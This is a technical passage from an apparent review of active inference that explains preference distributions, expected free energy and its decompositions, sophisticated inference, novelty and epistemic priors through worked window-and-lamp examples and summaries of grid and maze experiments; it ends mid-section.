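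The researchers varied the preferences in two ways. A *hard goal* puts nearly all the preferred probability on one tile, while a *soft goal* spreads it out, with less for tiles further from the target. *Goal shaping* gives the agent a different target at each step, so the targets trace a route. Without shaping, the target is the final tile at every step. The researchers trained ten agents for each of the four combinations for 200 episodes.

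| | Hard goal | Soft goal |
|---|---|---|
| With shaping | All agents succeeded from episode 8 onwards | Slower to learn, with some failures even after episode 17 |
| Without shaping | On the goal tile 14.2% of the time | On the goal tile 15% of the time |

An agent can be on the goal tile only at the last of its five time steps, so the figures in the bottom row cannot exceed 20 per cent. They correspond to success in about 71 and 75 per cent of episodes. With only ten agents of each kind, this small difference is weak evidence that soft goals help.

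Agents without shaping improved at first, but their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 before recovering. The researchers trace this drop to how agents compare predictions with preferences. Part of a plan's score is its *risk*, which in this experiment is the KL divergence between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers, summed over the steps. An untried plan can have a lower risk than a plan the agent knows works.

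For example, suppose an agent's preferences give probability 0.92 to the goal tile and 0.01 to each of the other eight. The agent is certain that one familiar plan leads through three other tiles to the goal. Each of those three tiles adds ln (1 / 0.01) = 4.61 to the plan's risk and the goal adds 0.08, for a total of 13.9. The agent has hardly tried a second plan, and considers all nine tiles equally likely at each of its four steps. Each step adds 1.91 to that plan's risk, for a total of only 7.6. With shaping, every tile on the familiar route is the preferred one at its step, and the familiar plan's risk falls to 0.33.

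Agents without shaping still reached the goal in most episodes, partly because they added up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended each action and chose the action with the highest total, rather than simply following the most probable plan. They also learned more about the grid, finding all six routes, whereas the shaped agents settled on one. The researchers suggest that this might make unshaped agents more robust if a route became blocked, but they did not test it.

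The shaped agents did well because the researchers gave them a route, as the training forces did for the mountain-car agent. Providing a route is easy on nine tiles but may be impossible in a complicated environment. Designers of reward functions face the same choice between rewarding only the final goal and rewarding progress towards it. The researchers accept the parallel and say that specifying a preference distribution is effectively designing a reward function.

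### Where the preferences come from

In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2012) use the free-energy principle to argue that an agent doesn't need to learn what is surprising, because being a particular kind of agent, such as a fish, already makes some states probable and others surprising. On this view, evolution supplies the most basic preferences. Friston and colleagues compare natural selection to a statistician choosing between models. Over many generations, selection sets the priors that constrain how each animal perceives and learns.

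An agent's typical states can differ from the states it prefers. Someone with lifelong back pain is in pain on most days and still prefers not to be. Evolution may have given people an aversion to pain, but then the preference reflects what helped their ancestors survive, not the person's own usual states.

Evolution also can't have supplied a specific preference for most of the things people pursue. Friston and colleagues say it would be difficult to write a reward function that explains why someone is reading their paper. An innate prior belief about reading that paper would be no more plausible, so they appeal to a more general belief that reading will reduce the reader's uncertainty.

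The designer of an artificial agent usually writes its preferences. Sajid and colleagues propose letting agents learn them instead, because good reward functions are hard to write. For example, they ask whether an agent that controls a thermostat should get a reward for turning on the heating only in winter. An agent that learns its preferences starts with vague ones and updates them from the outcomes it obtains. One simple method is to count outcomes. If an agent starts with a count of one each for light and dark, then sees light twice and dark eight times, its counts become 3 and 9, so its preference for light is 3/12, or 0.25.

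It has come to prefer the dark, like an agent that adapted to a week in the boarded-up corner. Sajid and colleagues defend such preferences by arguing that the outcomes an agent can achieve support its viability in that environment. But an achievable outcome can still be bad for the agent, and an agent that has learned all its preferences this way has no basis for judging its situation as bad.

Sajid and colleagues also tested agents without preferences by removing the reward from FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. Their active inference agent and a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent kept seeking information to improve their models, but a Q-learning agent, which learns the values of actions from reward, did not. An observer could easily mistake this exploration for a preference for the places the agent visits.

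### Wanting what one does not expect

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*. An agent should change a belief that doesn't match the world, whereas an unmet desire gives it a reason to change the world. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that explaining behaviour requires both beliefs, which track what is probable, and desires, which track what is valuable. They object to theories that replace the two with a single predictive model.

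Writing preferences as prior beliefs is difficult because people often want what they do not expect. A patient waiting for test results may expect bad news and hope for good news. Similarly, the window-and-lamp agent expects light at the window with probability 0.5 and prefers it with probability 0.8, so a single probability cannot represent both the expectation and the preference.

Defenders of a single model reply that the same prediction can work as a belief or as a desire, depending on the agent's confidence in it. This confidence is also called "precision", but it differs from the precision in the softmax rule. An agent revises the prediction if it is more confident in its senses, and acts to make the prediction come true if it is more confident in the prediction. Friston and colleagues demonstrated this by gradually lowering the mountain-car agent's confidence in what it had learned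 to expect. At first the car rocked back and forth, building up more momentum than it needed. As its confidence fell, it hesitated at the bottom of the hill and eventually stopped resisting gravity.

*Active inference and speech motor control* restates Yon and colleagues' objection that one prediction can't be a belief and a desire at the same time, because more confidence in the prediction means less confidence in the senses. A speaker has to know where her tongue is while she moves it to where it should be. If the prediction of the finished movement overrode her senses, she could not make corrections during the movement, but people do make them.

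Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, sees the dark-room problem as a dilemma for predictive processing, the wider family of theories that explain the mind by prediction. He argues that attempts to explain motivation by prediction alone either fail to fit the evidence or require too much computation. He thinks the free-energy principle may avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is not literally true of real systems. He allows that real animals may have various kinds of motivational states consistent with the principle.

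One reply is that some predictions take priority over others. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) calls these "first priors" and uses them to explain how predictions can motivate action. This would fit hunger, since an animal should keep expecting food even after a week without any. But if priority means that the agent acts on a prediction instead of revising it to match the evidence, then the prediction has the direction of fit of a desire, and the distinction between beliefs and desires is still needed even though both are called predictions.

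Van de Cruys and colleagues appeal to optimism, but this has a similar weakness, because an agent must want something before it can be optimistic about getting it.

### Keeping forecasts and preferences apart

Most formal models of decision-making in active inference have two distributions, a forecast of what a plan will lead to and the preference distribution P̃. In *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013), the agent has a prior belief that its actions will minimise the KL divergence between the states it desires and the states it can attain, which requires a separate distribution for each. The window-and-lamp agent can therefore give light a probability of 0.5 in its forecast and 0.8 in its preference distribution without contradiction.

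Combining the two distributions would distort the agent's beliefs. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) describes active inference models in which the agent's own distribution over observations is biased towards the ones it wants. Suppose the window-and-lamp agent is about to look at the window and uses 0.8 as its actual probability of seeing light. It still knows that L would have probability 0.9 if it saw light and 0.1 if it saw dark, so it must already believe L with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it is about to look at the lamp, where neither observation is informative, the same calculation gives 0.5. Its preference for light therefore makes it more confident of L when it plans to look at the window than when it plans to look at the lamp, even though looking does not change the state.

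Millidge and colleagues note that a biased model has one fewer degree of freedom than control as inference, which keeps the model of the world unbiased and encodes goals separately, as likelihoods. They connect the biased model with theories of cognition in which perception and action form one continuous loop and biased perception helps an agent to act. Such a bias might help with a practised movement, but an agent choosing between risky plans needs to know how likely each one is to fail.

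In models with two distributions, such as those in the grid experiment, preferences affect behaviour through the scores of plans. The agent's prior belief about which plan it will follow favours plans with better scores. A goal is therefore still a belief in a narrow sense, because the agent believes it will do what tends to bring light, but it does not have to believe that light is likely.

Separating the two distributions answers the objection by accepting the distinction between beliefs and desires. P̃ still has the form of a probability distribution, but it is no longer a forecast, so the agent would not be mistaken if light turned out to be rare. The logarithm of P̃ functions as a reward.

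The separation also weakens the connection with the free-energy principle, because there are now two kinds of surprise. Seeing dark at the window has a surprise of 0.69 under the agent's forecast and 1.61 under its preferences. Variational free energy bounds the first. An argument that agents must keep that surprise low does not show that they should act to avoid observations improbable under P̃.

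## How an active inference agent chooses what to do

An active inference agent compares plans by their *expected free energy*, G, and favours the plans with the lowest G. A plan's G is lower when the agent's forecast under that plan better fits its preference distribution P̃, and when the agent would learn more. Researchers disagree about whether the free-energy principle leads to this score, but it is the standard one in active inference models of decision-making.

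### Scoring observations that have not happened yet

Variational free energy, F, scores a belief against an observation the agent has already made. It can't score a plan in the same way, because the agent doesn't yet know what it will observe. Before the agent looks at the window, its model gives light and dark a probability of 0.5 each, so the agent has to average over both. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston and colleagues explain that the "expected" in expected free energy, G, refers to this average over future observations. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) describes F as the special case of G for the present, when the agent knows its observations and no future action can change them.

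The definition of G uses three distributions. If a stands for a plan, which may contain only one action, they are:

- q(s | a), the probability the agent gives to hidden state s if it follows the plan;
- q(o | a), the probability it gives to observation o, which is the average of p(o | s, a) over the predicted states;
- q(s | o, a), the belief it would hold after observing o, according to Bayes' rule.

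Expected free energy is then

G(a) = Σ q(o, s | a) ln [q(s | a) / (P̃(o) q(s | o, a))],

where the sum runs over every pair of an observation and a state. The formula resembles the one for F, but P̃(o) has replaced the agent's forecast of the observation. The belief on top of the fraction is the one the agent holds before the new observation. If it were the belief after the observation, the two beliefs would cancel and G would contain no term for information.

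### Two ways to divide the score

The logarithm separates into a part with the preferences and a part with the beliefs, which gives the form that Wei describes as the most common:

G(a) = −Σ q(o | a) ln P̃(o) − Σ q(o | a) KL[q(s | o, a) ‖ q(s | a)].

The *pragmatic value* of a plan is Σ q(o | a) ln P̃(o), the average log preference for what the agent expects to observe. Its *epistemic value* is the average KL divergence between the agent's belief after the observation and its belief before. G is the negative of their sum, so a plan scores well (has a low G) if the agent expects it to lead to preferred observations or to change its beliefs a lot.

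The same quantity has another division. By Bayes' rule, q(s | a) / q(s | o, a) equals q(o | a) / p(o | s, a). Substituting this into the definition gives

G(a) = KL[q(o | a) ‖ P̃(o)] + Σ q(s | a) H[p(o | s, a)].

The KL divergence is the *risk*, which measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The remaining sum is the *ambiguity*, which measures how uncertain the observation would still be if the agent knew the state. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* compares risk with the complexity term in F, and ambiguity with the accuracy term.

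Wei connects the two divisions through an identity:

epistemic value = entropy of the predicted observations − ambiguity.

An agent therefore learns most from observations that it cannot predict now but could predict if it knew the hidden state.

### The window and the lamp

At the window, the agent expects light with probability 0.5. Its preferences are 0.8 for light and 0.2 for dark, so the pragmatic value is 0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 0.2 = −0.916. Seeing either light or dark would change its belief by a KL divergence of 0.368, so the average KL divergence is also 0.368. Subtracting both quantities gives G = −(−0.916) − 0.368 = 0.548.

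At the lamp, the agent expects light with probability 0.7. The pragmatic cost is −0.7 ln 0.8 − 0.3 ln 0.2 = 0.639. The agent's belief would stay at 0.5 whatever it saw, so the epistemic value is zero and G is 0.639.

| | WINDOW | LAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic cost | 0.916 | 0.639 |
| Epistemic value | 0.368 | 0 |
| **G = pragmatic cost − epistemic value** | **0.548** | **0.639** |
| Risk | 0.223 | 0.028 |
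| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.611 |
| **G = risk + ambiguity** | **0.548** | **0.639** |

The agent favours the window, although the lamp shows light more often. The lamp's risk is close to zero because its 0.7 probability of light is near the preferred 0.8, but its ambiguity is high because its observations would be just as unpredictable even if the agent knew the state.

An agent may learn nothing even when ambiguity is low. In the boarded-up corner, ambiguity and epistemic value are both zero.

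Whether the agent favours the window depends on how strongly it wants light. If the rewards behind its preferences double, P̃(light) rises to 0.94. G becomes 1.079 for the window and 0.892 for the lamp, so the agent favours the lamp. The switch occurs at a P̃(light) of about 0.86. Below that, the information at the window is worth more to the agent than the lamp's better chance of light.

Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, define risk over hidden states instead, for agents that prefer some states to others. If the agent prefers L with probability 0.8, its risk is 0.223 wherever it looks. The choice then depends on ambiguity, and G is 0.548 for the window and 0.834 for the lamp. Da Costa and colleagues show that risk over states equals risk over observations plus another divergence, which they suggest treating as approximately zero. That approximation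 fails at the lamp, where every belief about the state predicts light with probability 0.7. The risk over observations is therefore zero, and the neglected divergence is the full 0.223.

Removing parts of G also recovers several older theories. Without preferences, only information gain remains, which statisticians use to design experiments. If the agent can see the state without error, ambiguity disappears and the agent minimises risk, as in a method engineers call KL control. With pragmatic value alone, the agent maximises expected utility. In the example, an agent without preferences would choose the window, and an agent with only pragmatic value would choose the lamp.

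### From scores to choices

The agent turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, using −G as the value of each plan:

probability of plan a = exp(−βG(a)) / Σ exp(−βG(a′)).

At a precision β of 1, the agent chooses the window with probability 0.523, because the two scores differ by only 0.091. The probability rises to 0.612 at a precision of 5 and to 0.860 at 20. Raising the precision never changes which plan the agent favours, because precision multiplies all of G. Doubling the rewards did change the favoured plan, because rewards affect only the pragmatic part of G.

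*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes random exploration, which comes from low precision, from exploration aimed at gaining information. Both can lead an agent to the window. An agent with no epistemic value in its score would still look there 43 per cent of the time at a precision of 1, but almost never at a precision of 20. In some models the agent infers its own precision as it goes along, and Da Costa and colleagues link this inference to the firing of dopamine neurons.

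### One cycle of the algorithm

At each time step, the agent goes through the following steps:

1. It updates its belief about the hidden state from the latest observation, by minimising F.
2. It rolls out each plan, using its model to predict the states and observations at every future step.
3. It computes G for each of those steps and adds up the results.
4. It applies the softmax rule to the totals.
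5. It adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with the same action, then takes the most probable action or draws one at random according to these totals.
6. It makes a new observation and starts again.

Suppose the agent can look again after choosing the window and seeing light. Its belief in L is now 0.9, so it expects light at the window with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The pragmatic cost of another look at the window has fallen to 0.473 and the epistemic value to 0.146, so G is 0.326. G for the lamp is still 0.639. At a precision of 1, the agent returns to the window with probability 0.578.

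If the agent saw dark instead, its belief in L is 0.1 and it expects light at the window with probability 0.18. G for the window rises to 1.214, and the agent chooses the lamp with probability 0.640. After one informative look, it usually goes where it is more likely to see light.

Some models use more than G in the fourth step. In *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, the agent scores plans by G alone before it considers perceptual evidence, and by G + F afterwards, where F measures how well each plan explains the observations so far. Da Costa and colleagues also allow a separate prior over plans, which can favour some plans regardless of their G.

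### Too many plans

An agent with k actions and T steps to plan has kᵀ possible plans. Four actions over four steps, as in the grid experiment, give 256 plans, but five actions over eight steps give 390,625. The standard algorithm scores every permitted plan, so modellers have to keep the problem small or give the agent a short list of plans.

The agent can save work by abandoning a plan early. Da Costa and colleagues describe a rule that stops scoring a plan once its G is far above the lowest found so far. They cite evidence that people also stop considering a plan when they encounter a large loss while thinking it through. They acknowledge that the rule does not save enough work for long plans.

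An agent can also plan on two levels. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) simulated a rodent that had to visit four places in a maze in the right order. The upper level chose the next place, and the lower level found the way there. Collecting four rewards took about 32 moves. A single-level agent planning that far ahead, with four possible moves at each step, would have more than 10¹⁹ plans to consider.

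*Tree search* builds plans one action at a time and concentrates on the promising ones. The program follows a branch to its end, adds possible next actions, estimates their scores, and uses them to revise the scores of earlier actions. Common versions add a bonus for rarely visited branches. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues, 2021) uses expected free energy to guide the search instead. Its agent coped with branching problems designed to mislead methods based on random sampling, and it matched leading methods on RockSample, a large standard problem in which a robot must find out which rocks are worth collecting. Tree search makes larger problems manageable, but an agent that searches only part of the tree can miss the best plan.

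### Planning on future beliefs

A fixed plan can't include an instruction like "look at the window, then stay if it is light and go to the lamp if it is dark". The agent can still behave this way by making a new plan after each observation, but it doesn't account for this replanning when it scores its first action. Wei shows that the usual score projects the agent's belief forward using only the effects of its actions, without the updates from future observations.

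Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, proposed an agent that does include those updates. Besides asking what would happen if it took an action, the agent asks "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that". Its score is recursive:

G(b, a) = immediate G + Σ q(o | b, a) G(b′, a′),

where b is the current belief, b′ is the belief after observing o, and a′ is the next action. In their version the agent averages over its likely next actions. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, use the next action with the lowest G. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends the same recursion to two agents by alternating between the actions of one and the other.

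With two looks in the window-and-lamp example, the difference is considerable:

| Two looks | Usual score | Score with updated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Window, window | 1.096 | 1.318 |
| Window, lamp | 1.187 | 1.187 |
| Lamp, window | 1.187 | 1.187 |
| Lamp, lamp | 1.278 | 1.278 |
| Window, then window after light or lamp after dark | Not a fixed plan | 1.031 |

The usual score ranks two looks at the window as the best plan because it gives the second look as much epistemic value as the first. The total gain of 0.736 is impossible because the agent starts with only 0.693 of uncertainty about the state. Once the score includes the updated beliefs, the second look's epistemic value is 0.146 and the plan falls from first place to last. The best course is to let the second action depend on the first observation. Its score is 0.548 + 0.5 × 0.326 + 0.5 × 0.639 = 1.031, which is the G of the first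 look plus the average of what follows light and what follows dark.

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* identifies another weakness of the standard algorithm. The probability of a first action depends on all the plans that begin with it, including those the agent would never carry out. Suppose one action leads to one excellent plan with a G of 0 and nine hopeless ones, while another leads to ten mediocre plans, each with a G of 2. At a precision of 1, the mediocre plans have a combined weight of 10 × e⁻² = 1.35, against about 1 for the other ten, so the agent chooses the wrong action. The recursive agent avoids this mistake if it assumes it will choose the best action at each later step.

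This kind of planning takes a lot of computation, because the tree now branches at every possible observation as well as at every action. Friston and colleagues stop following a branch when the probability of an action or observation drops below 1/16. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) points out that the agent may then miss preferred observations deeper in the tree, and proposes dynamic programming, which finds the best actions by working backwards from the last step. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) also notes that the recursion is closely related to dynamic programming.

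Friston and colleagues tested their agent as a simulated rat in a maze. One of two upper arms held a reward and the other a punishment, and a cue in the lower arm showed which arm held the reward with 95 per cent accuracy. The rat had two moves in each of 32 trials. After the first couple of trials, the reward was always on the left.

A sophisticated rat that planned two moves ahead visited the cue confidently and switched to going straight to the reward at trial 16. A rat that planned only one move ahead was less sure about visiting the cue and switched at trial 10. When Friston and colleagues made the cue mildly unpleasant, the sophisticated rat still used it and switched at trial 12, but the other rat stayed at the centre and never learned where the reward was.

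These rats differed in how far ahead they looked as well as in how they treated future beliefs, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from sophistication. Measuring that would require a third rat that used fixed plans of two moves. Looking far enough ahead mattered in a later simulation, where the rat had to cross an eight-by-eight maze and already knew which squares would give it a shock. Rats that planned one or three moves ahead got stuck behind a barrier near the target. A rat that planned four moves ahead found the shortest route, even though that route sometimes led away from the target.

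### Novelty

So far the agent has known the probability of each observation given the hidden state. If it doesn't know these probabilities, which are parameters of its model, it can learn about them too. The expected information gain about parameters is called *novelty*, and the expected gain about hidden states is sometimes called *salience*. G decreases by the sum of the two gains.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with tea. Someone who wonders whether there is milk in the fridge is uncertain about a state, and can find out by looking. Someone who wonders what milky tea tastes like is uncertain about a parameter, which looking in the fridge won't resolve.

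Agents usually represent what they know about such probabilities by counts of past observations. Suppose the agent knows the window exactly but has to estimate the lamp's probability of light from its counts. The estimate is 0.7, and the agent knows that the lamp is the same in both states. The novelty of another look depends on how many observations support the estimate:

| Total count for the lamp | Novelty | G for the lamp |
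|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.183 | 0.456 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.592 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.634 |

With a total count of 2, the lamp has a lower G than the window's 0.548, so the agent looks at the lamp out of curiosity about the lamp itself. As the counts increase, the novelty decreases and the agent favours the window again. The simulations by Friston and colleagues use a simpler approximation of novelty, which for two possible observations is 1 / (2 × total count).

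Salience and novelty can favour opposite choices. To identify the hidden state, an agent should seek observations that depend on the state in a clear and known way, but to improve its model it should seek the ones it knows least about. Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated a choice between an arm with a small certain reward and an arm with a larger reward of unknown probability. The agent favoured the risky arm at first because choosing it helped the agent learn that probability. If the probability were known to be 50 per cent, the agent would not have this reason to choose the risky arm, even though the next outcome would be just as uncertain.

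*Active inference and artificial reasoning* adds a third kind of information gain, about the structure of the model. The agent considers several hypotheses about the rule behind its observations and chooses actions whose results would best distinguish between them.

Friston and colleagues also used the eight-by-eight maze to study novelty. They removed the rat's knowledge of which squares gave shocks and its preference for the centre. In 64 moves it visited nearly every square, because each one became less novel once the rat had been there. When they removed the novelty term as well, the rat returned to its starting square after one move and stayed there. When they restored both the preference for the centre and the novelty term, the rat explored mainly around the places it preferred. Within four visits of eight moves each, it had learned enough to take the shortest route to the centre.

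## Whether expected free energy is justified

The agent in the last section looks at the window only because its score subtracts the information it expects to gain. Without that subtraction it would look at the lamp. A designer could leave the term out, so including it needs a justification. One possible reason is that G follows from minimising free energy, in which case an agent that perceives by lowering F should also act by lowering G. Another is that agents that seek information collect more reward.

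According to Wei, the most widely accepted case for expected free energy (G) is still that it is intuitive and looks like free energy (F). When G was introduced in 2015, the argument was roughly that agents which minimise F should choose actions that minimise G.

### Averaging free energy over the future

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021) found in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the natural extension of F into the future has no information-seeking term and can even discourage exploration.

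The window-and-lamp example shows why. Before looking, an agent can average F over the observations it predicts. Complexity, the part of F that measures how far the belief moves, is then on average equal to the expected information gain, and it is added to F. The average F is 0.693 at the window, of which 0.368 is complexity, and 0.611 at the lamp, where complexity is zero. An agent that minimised this average would choose the lamp and miss the expected information gain of 0.368 at the window.

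This calculation leaves out the agent's preferences. We can include them by replacing the forecast of each observation with P̃(o), as the definition of G does. If the agent's later beliefs are exact, the average is then −Σ q(o | a) ln P̃(o), which is the pragmatic cost alone. G equals this cost minus the information gain.

| Score (lower is better) | WINDOW | LAMP | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F, without preferences | 0.693 | 0.611 | Lamp |
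| Average F, with preferences | 0.916 | 0.639 | Lamp |
| G | 0.548 | 0.639 | Window |

In perception, the complexity term usefully stops an agent from moving its belief further than the evidence warrants. That gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid evidence. The curiosity in G comes from defining it to compare the preferences with the belief before the observation instead of the belief after it.

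Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley proposed another objective, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. This objective has a clear rationale and contains an information-gain term. But if the desired future specifies only observations, the divergence is just the risk, which is 0.223 at the window and 0.028 at the lamp. The agent would choose the lamp, so an objective can include information gain and still lead to different choices from G.

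### A derivation from physics

Some defenders of G start from the free-energy principle instead of from F. They treat the agent as a physical system that keeps to its characteristic states, and ask which courses of action are probable for such a system. Wei reports that this derivation needs a "precise agent" assumption, under which the agent's future actions and observations have the same entropy. He considers it an open question whether real environments satisfy this assumption.

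The assumption is demanding if taken literally. An agent that always looks at the window has an action entropy of zero, but its first observation has an entropy of 0.693. The derivation would not apply to this agent, although it might apply to one whose actions were as varied as its observations. The derivation also depends on the steady states and Markov blankets of the free-energy principle, so the objections to those apply to it too.

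### Curiosity as a prior belief

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, left F as it was and changed the agent's model. A planning agent already multiplies its model by a preference distribution. Nuijten and his co-authors, who work at Eindhoven University of Technology, multiply it by three further factors, which they call *epistemic priors*. If θ stands for the unknown parameters of the model, the priors are proportional to:

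- exp(H[q(s | a)]), which favours plans that keep many future states open;
- exp(−H[q(o | s, θ)]), with the entropy averaged over θ, which favours states with predictable observations;
- exp(KL[q(θ | o, s) ‖ q(θ | s)]), which favours observations that teach the agent about the parameters.

With these priors, the free energy of the enlarged model separates into

F = average G of the agent's plans + complexity + a constant.

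Here G is the version of expected free energy that measures risk over states and subtracts novelty. Minimising F gives a softmax over −G, adjusted for the complexity of each plan and for any prior preference among plans. Complexity measures how far the agent's beliefs about the future depart from its original model. Nuijten and colleagues obtain this formula by minimising a single free energy, which is their contribution, and point out that the formula itself is not new.

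Suppose the window-and-lamp agent prefers the hidden state L, with P̃(L) = 0.8, and keeps its forecasts equal to those of its model. Each prior then contributes one factor to the weight of a look:

| Factor | WINDOW | LAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for L | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Prior for open states | 2 | 2 |
| Prior for predictable observations | 0.722 | 0.543 |
| Product | 0.578 | 0.434 |
| exp(−G) | 0.578 | 0.434 |

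The third prior has no effect because the agent knows the parameters. With the epistemic priors, the agent chooses the window with probability 0.57, whereas the two looks would have equal weight without them.

Nuijten and colleagues tested the epistemic priors in a T-shaped maze. One of its two arms held a reward, and a cue outside the arms showed which one. Over 200 episodes, the agent with the priors always visited the cue and always found the reward. An agent without them never visited the cue and found the reward 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Sophisticated inference and standard planning with G also succeeded every time, so the new formulation matched existing agents in this maze.

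### Do the priors justify G or restate it?

Nuijten and colleagues argue that their result brings planning into line with the free-energy principle, since perception, learning and planning all minimise the same kind of quantity. They also acknowledge that they constructed the priors to make G appear, not to encode beliefs that an agent would intuitively hold.

Each prior in the table above is the exponential of a term in −G, so multiplying the priors adds the terms. The same method works for any score. For example, reversing the sign of the exponent in the second prior would favour states with unpredictable observations. The lamp would then have a weight of 1.84 and the window 1.38, so the agent would choose the lamp while still minimising free energy. Whether the agent is curious or seeks noise therefore depends on the priors, not on free-energy minimisation.

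These priors are also unusual because they depend on q, the belief that the inference is supposed to find, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference starts. The agent has to search for a belief that is optimal under the priors that the belief itself produces. This search converged in every environment Nuijten and colleagues tried, but the need for it weakens the claim that planning is just inference in a model the agent already has.

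So the result mostly restates G rather than justifying it. A defender could still argue that evolution supplied the epistemic priors because animals that sought information survived more often, just as it may have supplied the preference for a body temperature of 37 degrees. But that argument would work equally well if curiosity had nothing to do with free energy, because it rests on how well curious animals survive.

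The restatement is useful in practice because the agent holds a joint belief about states and actions. This gives it a policy that chooses actions according to its current state, which a list of fixed plans can't do. Nuijten and colleagues demonstrated this in a "Reactivity Maze". The agent could visit a cue that revealed the correct goal, but leaving the cue put it in a random location, so it had to react to where it landed to use the information. The correct goal was worth 1, a wrong one −1, and a safe exit 0.33.

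| Agent | Visited the cue | Reached the correct goal | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | 0.96 |
| Standard planning with G | 66% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Plain inference | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Planning correction only | 0% | 17% | 0.18 |

The standard agent undervalued the cue because no fixed plan could use it. The last row refers to a change in the objective that the Eindhoven group examined more closely in its next paper.

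### Why inference is not yet planning

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble with an even chance of +3 or −3. The gamble's average reward is 0. If the agent treats the choice as inference, it weights each outcome by exp(reward). The sure option's weight is e¹ = 2.72. The gamble's weight is 0.5 × e³ + 0.5 × e⁻³ = 10.07, nearly all of it from winning. The agent therefore gambles with probability 10.07 / 12.79 = 0.79.

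The agent gambles because inference adjusts everything uncertain to fit the preferences, including outcomes the agent doesn't control. Given that it gambles, the agent believes it will win with probability 0.998. Moving this belief away from 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.68 nats to the free energy, but it raises the expected reward from 0 to 2.99.

An agent takes the sure option with probability 0.73 if it keeps the odds even, computes the expected rewards and then applies a softmax.

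Planning with epistemic priors alone is still inference of this kind. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* therefore adds a *planning correction*, taken from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2024), to the free energy. The correction is the entropy of the agent's actions in each state, H[q(aₜ | sₜ₋₁)]. Since the agent minimises the total, it favours policies that leave less uncertainty about what it will do.

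The correction matters most when a choice leads to further choices. In the last section, ten mediocre plans could outweigh one excellent plan that shared its first action with nine hopeless ones. Plain inference has the same problem because it averages over later options as if the agent might take any of them. With the correction, the agent assumes it will take the best later option, so it always chooses the action that leads to the excellent plan.

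Both Eindhoven papers also say that the correction stops agents from counting on luck, but it doesn't in the gamble. According to a theorem in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, the corrected agent looks for the policy with the highest average of exp(reward). That average is 10.07 for the gamble and 2.72 for the sure reward, so the agent now gambles every time. The agent that preferred the sure reward did so because it kept its forecast at even odds, which is a separate requirement from the correction.

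| Rule | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|
| Plain inference | 79% |
| Plain inference with the planning correction | 100% |
| Softmax on expected reward | 27% |
| Softmax on −G, with forecasts kept at the true odds | 42% |

The last agent gambles more often than the one above it because varied outcomes improve a policy's score under G. Scaling down the rewards is another remedy. If the corrected agent multiplies every reward by less than about 0.24 before taking exponentials, it chooses the sure option, because the exponential is nearly linear over a small range. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that different multipliers correspond to different attitudes to risk.

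### The table of corrections

The central result of *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* is that epistemic priors can be rewritten exactly as entropies added to F. This puts four kinds of planning on one scale, where a plus sign marks a penalty and a minus sign a bonus:

| Objective | Added to F at each step |
|---|---|
| Plain inference | Nothing |
| Cross-entropy planning | + H[q(aₜ \| sₜ₋₁)] |
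| Risk-minimising planning | + H[q(aₜ \| sₜ₋₁)] − H[q(sₜ \| sₜ₋₁, aₜ)] |
| Planning with G | + H[q(aₜ \| sₜ₋₁)] − H[q(sₜ \| sₜ₋₁, aₜ)] + 2H[q(oₜ \| sₜ, θ)] − H[q(oₜ \| sₜ)] |

*Plain inference* minimises the free energy of the model and its preferences, with the results seen in the gamble.

*Cross-entropy planning* adds only the planning correction. It is named after the quantity left to minimise, the average of −ln P̃ over the states the agent predicts. Minimising this average is the same as maximising expected reward, but only if the agent's forecasts stay equal to its model's.

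*Risk-minimising planning* uses the prior for open states to add a bonus for the entropy of the next state. Subtracting this entropy from the cross-entropy gives the risk, which is the KL divergence from the preferred states. If every action has only one possible result, the bonus is zero and the objective is the same as in the row above.

*Planning with G* adds two terms for observations. One of the two copies of H[q(oₜ | sₜ, θ)] is the ambiguity. The other copy minus H[q(oₜ | sₜ)] is the negative of the novelty. The novelty is how much less predictable an observation is when the agent doesn't know the parameters than when it does, which is how much the agent can learn about them from the observation.

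The paper concludes that proper planning with G needs both the planning correction and the epistemic terms. The table shows what someone who accepts ordinary free-energy minimisation must also accept to arrive at G. F does not determine the sign of any of these entropies, so they all need some other justification.

### Three grid worlds

The experiments in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* remove the terms one at a time. Each method played 1,000 episodes in three environments, and in each of them the agent did not know the layout:

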